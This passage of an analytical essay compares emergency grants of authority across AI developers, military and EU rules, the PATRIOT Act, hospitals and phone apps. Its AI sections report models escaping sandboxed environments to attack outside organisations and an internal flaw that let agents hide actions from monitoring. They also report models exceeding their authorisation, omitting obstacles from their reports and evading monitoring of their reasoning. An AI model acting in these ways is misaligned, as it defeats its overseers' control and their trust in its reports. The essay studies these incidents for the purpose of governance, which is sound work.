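In July, OpenAI's agents had already harmed another company, and the benefit of the next training run was still to come. A bias towards whatever is immediate favours restriction in that situation, though the same bias leads an engineer to grant access during an outage. These pauses are therefore consistent with the account of why overseers grant access in a crisis, and they show that an overseer can tighten its rules quickly when the harm is immediate.

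The pressure to resume came soon afterwards. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next model, because the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, but promised to release it eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), 27 days after the slowdown.

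OpenAI had written the threshold into its safety policy beforehand, and it used the delay to gather evidence. In tests designed to tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company therefore kept to its plan. The plan's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow release.

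OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at first, and plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Loosening a limit according to plan isn't time-inconsistent, but OpenAI hasn't published the conditions under which it would loosen one. Without them, outsiders couldn't tell a planned change from a concession to impatient customers.

An incident in September tested the August terms. OpenAI had already added controls to keep risky work off the internet, but a research model found a configuration error and gained limited access. The company halted training again and resumed on 1 October with a general ban on internet access for its most advanced models in training. The only published figure for the length of the pause is 11 days, from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which would put its start at about 20 September.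 NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's access to 2 September, while other reports point to the 20th. If NDTV is right, more than two weeks passed before the halt.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. Because OpenAI resumed partly on the basis of its monitoring, the unverified fixes leave part of its case for resuming unconfirmed.

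The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, in one case as early as April. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The breaches in April prompted no pause then because Anthropic had not yet noticed them, and an overseer's willingness to stop helps only once it has detected the harm.

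### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in this record that OpenAI permanently withdrew. In late September, the company explained that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, which counts against the idea that a developer under commercial pressure always releases.

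OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money itself. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI hurried, because in a close race nearly every release falls near a rival's announcement or a funding round.

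Better evidence would show whether the new model had overcome the faults that stopped the old one. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

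That is close to one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. But the comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 did. OpenAI may also have accepted a small decline in honest reporting once the model stayed within its authority. Outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same tests to tell whether the company kept or lowered its September standard.

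The test scores may also be less informative than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because later models are harder to test and face greater challenges.

### The cases that stay private

Developers choose most of what outsiders learn about such decisions. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much as it did about the July incident. OpenAI also voluntarily gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research access to information about the attack, and their six-day investigation led to a 91-page report.

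The incident might have become public even if OpenAI had not confessed. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that OpenAI may have confessed because law enforcement was already investigating, and asks how many similar incidents remain unknown.

A company that catches a model misbehaving has good reason to publicise the incident if it paused work, because pausing looks responsible, and to keep quiet if it carried on. Suppose that developers discover 20 serious incidents in a year and pause after ten of them. If they publish eight of those ten and one of the others, the public sees nine incidents, eight of which ended in a pause, so pausing looks like the normal response even though it happened only half the time.

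The 2026 cases therefore show that developers sometimes withdraw a model's permissions. They don't show how often this happens or rule out that Shlegeris's prediction has already come true somewhere. An outside body with continuous access to a company's incident records could count both the withdrawals and any cases that fit the prediction.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over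 a competitor.

Unlike the payment team's rule, which restricts an agent, the pledge restricted a developer, so dropping it gave no model access to anything. The two limits are still connected, because a company that no longer expects to pause will sooner have more capable models to put to work, and will have to decide what each may do. They also fail differently, since an engineer can withdraw a credential without asking anyone else, but the value of one company's pause depends heavily on what its competitors do.

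Anthropic defends the change by pointing to that dependence. It argues that if one developer stops to put safety measures in place and the others carry on, the careful company loses influence and the public may be no safer. Critics think the company dropped the promise when keeping it began to look expensive. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses leading AI companies, has warned more generally that many of them are quietly walking back safety commitments, though in this case Anthropic published the new policy.

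One can tell a revised judgement from time inconsistency by asking what Anthropic would have written in 2023 if it had known the circumstances of 2026. Competition can't have surprised it much, because a pledge to pause matters only when a developer has a reason to keep going, and the most obvious reason is to avoid losing ground to rivals. But Anthropic may have hoped that other developers would make the same promise or that governments would require it. If Anthropic would have written "pause, unless our rivals refuse to" in 2023 with that knowledge, version 3.0 only adds an exception that the first version should have contained.

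A pledge can also be time-inconsistent without any impatience. Suppose a pause by every developer would prevent 10 units of harm, while a pause by only one company would cause 2, because less careful rivals would pull ahead. A public promise to pause whatever the others do is worth making if it has more than a one-in-six chance of persuading them. If they refuse, keeping the promise only causes the 2 units of harm, so even a company that cares only about safety will drop it. Rivals who foresee this will mostly disregard the promise from the start, just as the people on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain ignore a government's warnings.

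If Anthropic's own models were the main danger, it should keep its promise to pause, because pausing alone would prevent harm whatever its rivals did. Anthropic profits from concluding otherwise, which is a reason for someone who doesn't to check its argument. A promise to pause whenever its rivals do would avoid the problem of pausing alone, but each company would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

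Developers continued to pause voluntarily after February. Anthropic paused some of its training environments six months later, when it no longer had the pledge, and OpenAI stopped training twice. Those pauses lasted days or weeks and followed incidents. The old pledge was supposed to apply before an incident and for as long as the company lacked adequate control, and no developer has yet shown that it would accept a pause on those terms.

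### A waiver for urgent military need

Armed forces have a strong reason to write exceptions in advance, because refusing a system the authority to act can lead to deaths within seconds. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Under the version issued in 2023, senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

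The waiver's one clear advantage as an escape clause is that a single, very senior official decides, so a unit that wants a new weapon quickly can't approve its own request. That official is also far from the fighting and may feel less pressure than the commander who is asking, although a war that is going badly would put pressure on both.

The clause has no end date, and "urgent military need" is harder to check afterwards than a condition such as twenty minutes of lost payments. Suppose the Deputy Secretary lets a unit field an autonomous drone during an offensive. By the time the offensive ends, the unit has trained with the drone and stopped practising without it. Somebody then has to propose withdrawing the drone or putting it through the review it skipped, and neither step has an automatic deadline. No waiver appears to be on the public record, so there is no evidence either that the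 clause works well or that temporary approvals become permanent.

The waiver concerns whether the armed forces may have a weapon, and a separate decision governs what the weapon may do in the moment. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the directive requires human judgement in that second decision but provides no mechanism for it. The commander is responsible for a decision she did not make if a system acts by default and finishes before a human can intervene.

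Oktenli proposes enforcing permissions outside the AI model, so that an enemy can't lift the restrictions by manipulating the model. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. It could move or gather more sensor data without approval, but would need a person's explicit approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm.

Aborting is a safe default only when waiting is safe. OpenAI can pause a training run after 30 minutes of doubt and lose little except time, but a ship under missile attack could be lost if its defences waited for an officer who was already injured. In such cases the commander has to authorise a class of actions beforehand, and the risk then lies in how broad she makes that class and when she sets the authorisation to end. A mechanism outside the model would enforce whatever she decided, including a limit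 she had relaxed too far.

Oktenli rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed because an adversary wouldn't do the same. Anthropic defends its new policy with the same kind of argument, which can justify loosening almost any limit as long as the rival seems likely to move first. Oktenli's proposal at least keeps the limit on the most serious actions regardless of what the other side does, but it is a design argument and has no test results.

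### Emergency authorisation in the EU

High-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in policing or critical infrastructure, must normally pass a conformity assessment, a check against the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, before anyone sells or uses them. As adopted in 2024, Article 46 of the Act allows a temporary exemption from that check.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|
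| Who can lift the rule | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | A national market surveillance authority |
| Grounds | Urgent military need | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health |
| Duration | No stated limit | A limited period, while the assessment is completed |
| What still applies | Legal review | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |

If a case is urgent enough, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have authorisation, as long as they request it without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. The market surveillance authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states of any authorisation it grants, and they then have 15 days to object.

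These provisions correct several faults of the American waiver. The assessment must still go ahead, so the temporary approval will end, and other governments can challenge it. Losing the results also penalises a police force that invoked an emergency without good reason. But an officer under pressure will discount a penalty that comes later, and deleting a result can't always reverse its effects, such as a shooting after a system wrongly identifies someone as an armed attacker.

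Tying the end of the exemption to the assessment instead of a fixed date can also encourage delay. The people who benefit from the system often supply the documents for the assessment, and they have less reason to hurry once they are allowed to use the system. The Act requires them to finish without undue delay, but people can disagree about what counts as undue. If the exemption lapsed on a fixed date, whoever wanted more time would have to make the case for it.

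No authority has yet had reason to use Article 46. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes. Legislators did this through an ordinary amendment to simplify the rules, without invoking an emergency, and the delay applies to every provider of such systems. An Article 46 exemption would have covered one system for a limited time, and a national authority would have had to justify it to the rest of the EU.

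## Emergency powers and emergency access outside AI

Nobody has yet used the EU's emergency exemption, and records of AI agents cover only months. Governments, hospitals and phone users have been granting exceptional authority for much longer, so the results are easier to see. These cases are useful comparisons when the authority took little effort to grant, was urgently needed, or became hard to reverse.

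### Powers that outlast a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a ratchet effect. Wars and depressions made it expand quickly, and it later shrank, but not to its earlier size. Wartime powers remained in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. Econlib cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Higgs also thought that crises changed people's beliefs about what government should do. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) stresses that his account depends on ideology and the constraints on government as well as crises.

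Rent control and the payment team's grant are both adopted urgently and are disruptive to reverse. Tenants arrange their lives around a controlled rent, and the payment company's customers come to rely on recovery within fifteen minutes. But a government that takes emergency powers expands its own authority, while an engineer who gives an agent write access gains none.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain much of the growth of government. In a critique that Econlib (2014) quotes, he points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments had also started growing before the First World War.

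Suppose a government spends 10 per cent of national income, and this share would rise by half a point a year in peacetime. A four-year war raises it to 30 per cent, and it then settles at 12. Four years of peace would also have brought it to 12, so the increase from 10 is not evidence of a ratchet. Similarly, if an agent steadily gains permissions because it is improving, it will have more of them after every outage than before, even if the outages made no difference.

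Higgs replies in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that spending is only one measure of government, and that there is no equally convenient data series for its scope and power. That is fair, but it makes his theory harder to test. A better test would follow a fixed list of emergency powers and record when each one ended.

### What became of 17 temporary powers

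The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2004 it added a seventeenth with the same expiry date, the "lone wolf" provision, which allows surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence of a link to a foreign power or terrorist group.

| What happened | Number | Examples |
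|---|---|---|
| Lapsed on the original date | 0 | – |
| Became permanent in March 2006 | 14 | Seizing voicemail with a search warrant, sharing information from wiretaps |
| Lapsed in March 2020 after repeated renewals | 3 | Roving wiretaps, access to business records, "lone wolf" surveillance |

Congress made 82 per cent of the USA PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent at the first serious review (Yeh and Doyle, 2006, *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*). Another 11 provisions in the same part of the Act never had an expiry date, although some of these, such as one on hiring translators, were not really emergency powers.

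Some of the 14 provisions may have deserved to become permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006), one that let phone and internet companies disclose customer records in an emergency had proved useful in several life-threatening situations. The case for others was weaker. Officials argued that letting two provisions on sharing information expire would send the wrong signal, and admitted they had seldom used a power to monitor intruders in computer systems. One of the 14 restricts the government by letting people sue it for wilfully misusing surveillance. The count shows that expiry dates often fail to end powers, but not that Congress was wrong to make each provision permanent.

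The other three provisions went through nine extensions of between five weeks and four and a half years. Two of them were supposed to last about four years and lasted more than 18. In September 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never relied on the "lone wolf" power in an investigation, but Congress kept renewing it (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The difficulty of reinstating a power can't explain these renewals, because nobody's work depended on an unused one. Legislators may have seen it as insurance against a rare attack, or feared being blamed if they dropped it and an attack followed. An overseer could keep an AI agent's unused access for the same reasons.

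The deadlines did give critics a chance to change the terms. In 2006, Congress required the FBI to show reasonable grounds before it demanded business records, and let the recipients challenge its orders in court. In 2013, the press revealed that the government was using the same provision to collect telephone records in bulk. The resulting dispute delayed renewal in 2015, so the three powers lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits. The leak probably mattered more than the deadline, but without the deadline, supporters of the programme could have avoided a vote.

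When the three provisions finally lapsed in 2020, most of the old law came back into force. The FBI could again demand only four types of business record, such as those of car rental companies and storage facilities, and needed specific facts about the person concerned. A year later, Congress still hadn't renewed the provisions. One possible reason the government could manage without the business-records power is that it had other ways to get the records. The Congressional Research Service had observed in 2006 that grand juries could demand the same material, and that officials could often get it with a national security letter, a demand that needs no judge's approval. The effect of the lapse was also softened because the expired powers still applied to investigations that had begun before the deadline and to earlier offences.

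### An expired law that still operates

A more recent lapse had even less effect at first. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 to give a version of an earlier presidential programme a legal basis. It expired on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, as AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports.

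Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval remains valid until March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over data risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports testimony by the Director of National Intelligence that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

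The payment company could make the same mistake with an agent. If a rule allowing emergency access expires on Friday but the agent's credential stays valid for a year, the agent can still change the database on Saturday. The credential has to expire when the rule does.

Section 702 also shows how difficult it can be to restore a power that has lapsed. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it. In November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), three senior officials, including the Attorney General, asked Congress to restore the law. Some supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Opponents object that legislators would then have no separate vote on requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages. A company could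 avoid a similar problem by keeping the renewal of an agent's emergency access separate from any upgrade that everyone needs.

### Who should decide on renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. The executive could use them for a week or two without legislative approval. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months, but the next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and all later ones 80 per cent. He expected nearly everyone to support such powers while the danger was obvious. As the danger receded, a growing minority would be able to end them.

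Section 702 is an ordinary law rather than an emergency decree, but a vote on it illustrates the effect. In April 2026, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029. That 55 per cent majority would be enough for Ackerman's first vote but not his second.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend executive discretion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it acts faster and knows more than they do. They also doubt that emergency powers generally ratchet upwards, since governments have often restored liberties after wars.

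Another drawback of a rising threshold is that it lets a small minority demand something unrelated in return for its votes. This can happen even under a simple majority rule. AP reports that Democrats refused to support an extension of Section 702 until President Trump withdrew his choice of acting intelligence director. Under an 80 per cent rule, just over a fifth of the legislature could do the same.

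For an overseer of an AI agent, the two positions apply at different times. Posner and Vermeule's argument is convincing at two in the morning, when only the engineer can see what is happening, but weak six weeks later, when her colleagues could learn everything she knows in a meeting. The payment company could let her grant one night of access on her own, but require the head of security to approve a second night and the board to approve anything longer.

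The best evidence on executive discretion comes from comparisons between countries. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and that half of the governments that had them declared a state of emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an earlier paper, *Emergencies* (2022), they examined whether such provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. After allowing for a disaster's severity, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where a state of emergency was easier to declare.

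Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected the result on deaths, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Countries with powerful executives may differ in other ways that affect how many people die, such as building quality. Even so, the findings are evidence against the claim that an executive with more freedom handles emergencies better.

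Making an emergency harder to declare may lead to more unconstitutional declarations. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations, or 13 per cent, as unconstitutional. Such declarations were more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Leaders may be evading the harder procedure, as an engineer might by borrowing a colleague's credential. Alternatively, a longer procedure may contain more steps where a government can break the rules. Still, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found signs that constitutional rules constrain even governments that took power in a military coup.

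Emergencies may also do lasting damage to the institutions that are supposed to end them. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 would otherwise have eroded in a given year, 7 would erode under an emergency, so most still would not. The emergency may not be the cause, because unrest can lead to both emergencies and erosion, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency.

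All these comparisons involve leaders who can use an emergency to increase their own power. The engineer on call has no such motive, so leaving the first decision to her is probably less risky than these comparisons suggest. They are more relevant to a product team that approves permissions for its own agent and gets credit for what the agent achieves.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Many hospitals restrict each employee to the patient records that her role normally requires. These limits can block a doctor who urgently needs a record, for example when a patient arrives unconscious or the doctor is covering another ward. The software therefore often has an exception mechanism, sometimes called "break the glass", that lets the doctor override the limit and read the record immediately. She usually gives a reason, and the system logs her actions for later review.

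Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital records system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They concluded that staff used the mechanism too often and too widely across the hospital for its uses to count as exceptions.

Staff may override access limits often because the limits are wrong, not because they are careless or nosy. If a doctor has to override a limit to read the records of patients she is treating, the hospital should learn from those overrides and rewrite the rule. Until it does, improper overrides are hard to spot, because a nurse who looks up a neighbour leaves one entry among thousands that look the same.

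Checking every override is rarely practical. If a large hospital had 1,000 a day and each took three minutes to check, the work would take 50 hours a day, or more than six people working full time. Checking only 2 per cent would take an hour a day, but a nurse who misused an override would have a 98 per cent chance of escaping notice. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

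The study compared role-based access with decision-based access, in which a decision about a patient's care opens the record to the staff who need it. According to the study, the second approach should ease the auditing problem and save staff the time they spend unblocking records. For the payment team, the equivalent would be to let the agent correct a particular database setting whenever an engineer opens an incident about it. The remaining overrides would be rare enough for someone to read.

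The hospital case is as urgent as the outage, and an override takes as little effort. It is weaker evidence on whether people can go back to the old rule, because this kind of override serves a particular need and leaves the doctor's normal access unchanged. At the hospital Rostad and Edsberg studied, the habit of overriding became permanent. An agent's overseer could fall into the same habit, even if every grant expired the next morning.

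### Permissions that phone apps request

Phone apps are closer to AI agents in that their permissions usually last. A user who lets an app read her contacts seldom thinks about it again. Researchers can also compare how many permissions successive versions of an app request.

In 2012, Wei and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of changes to Android apps' permissions. According to *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), they found that 90.46 per cent of changes were additions, or more than nine for every removal. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) took quarterly snapshots of Google's app store over 20 months and found that almost twice as many apps added permissions as removed them. This study counted apps, whereas Wei and colleagues counted changes, and an app can add several permissions at once, so the smaller ratio doesn't mean that growth had slowed.

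An app that adds video calls needs access to the camera, so requesting more permissions isn't necessarily permission creep. Requests for permissions an app doesn't use are better evidence. Wei and colleagues found that 44.8 per cent of apps requested permissions they apparently didn't use, and that this share was increasing. In the Google Play study, free apps and those with more than a million downloads were more likely to add permissions, which could reflect advertising or more features. Some apps dropped permissions and later requested them again, perhaps because their developers were unsure which ones the apps needed.

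In *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications*, Yu, Agarwal and Hong (2021) used stored program files from 135,536 apps to examine whether the apps encrypted their connections, scanned the phone for other apps, used permissions for sensitive data or tracked unique identifiers. They found a more encouraging trend, with behaviour improving overall as apps received updates, although many problems remained. An app can therefore accumulate permissions while becoming more careful with people's data. The same could be true of an agent, and an overseer who only counted its permissions would miss the improvement.

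Google also changed what an app could gain by requesting permissions. Early versions of Android made users accept every permission an app requested or give up the app. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) traces later additions, including prompts while the app is running, the power to revoke a permission after installation, and permissions that last for one use. Since 2020, Android has also withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has opened for a few months. This expiry works well for forgotten permissions because it ends only unused ones, but it would never have affected the payment team's agent, which used its access at every outage.

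Android still lets apps gain some permissions without a new prompt. It sorts permissions into groups, and if a user has approved one, an update can add another from the same group. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, searched for such expansions in 19.3 million app packages from 2013 to 2025. A Claude Code rule that allows every "python" command similarly permits more than it appears to.

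Granting a permission to an app takes as little effort as granting one to an AI agent, but the need is rarely urgent, and a user can usually revoke the permission without having to relearn anything. Apps still came to request more permissions. Permissions can therefore accumulate without emergencies, and a company that studied only its outages could miss much of the growth.

### Human deputies and software agents

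Governments and hospitals mostly grant emergency authority to people, whose working hours limit how much they can misuse it. That was true even of the FBI analysts who improperly searched the Section 702 database for information about protesters, rioters and political figures. An agent can work around the clock, and a company can run hundreds of copies with the same access. In the present-bias model, a permission caused a harm of 1 in every later period. If the team started running ten copies of the agent, the harm might rise to 10 without anyone granting a new permission.

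An AI agent also can't be punished or sued as a person can, so any legal responsibility falls on the company or the engineer. But the threat of legal action may not restrain human officials much. By February 2006, more than four years after Congress had given people the right to sue over misused surveillance, nobody had filed a claim under that provision and no agency had started disciplinary proceedings.

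Other differences make an agent easier to control. Software good enough to recognise bad overrides could check all 1,000 made in a day. Revoking an agent's credential needs no negotiation or severance pay, because the agent has no job to lose. Intelligence chiefs can lobby to keep their agencies' powers, but at the payment company the lobbying would come from staff who have come to depend on the agent.
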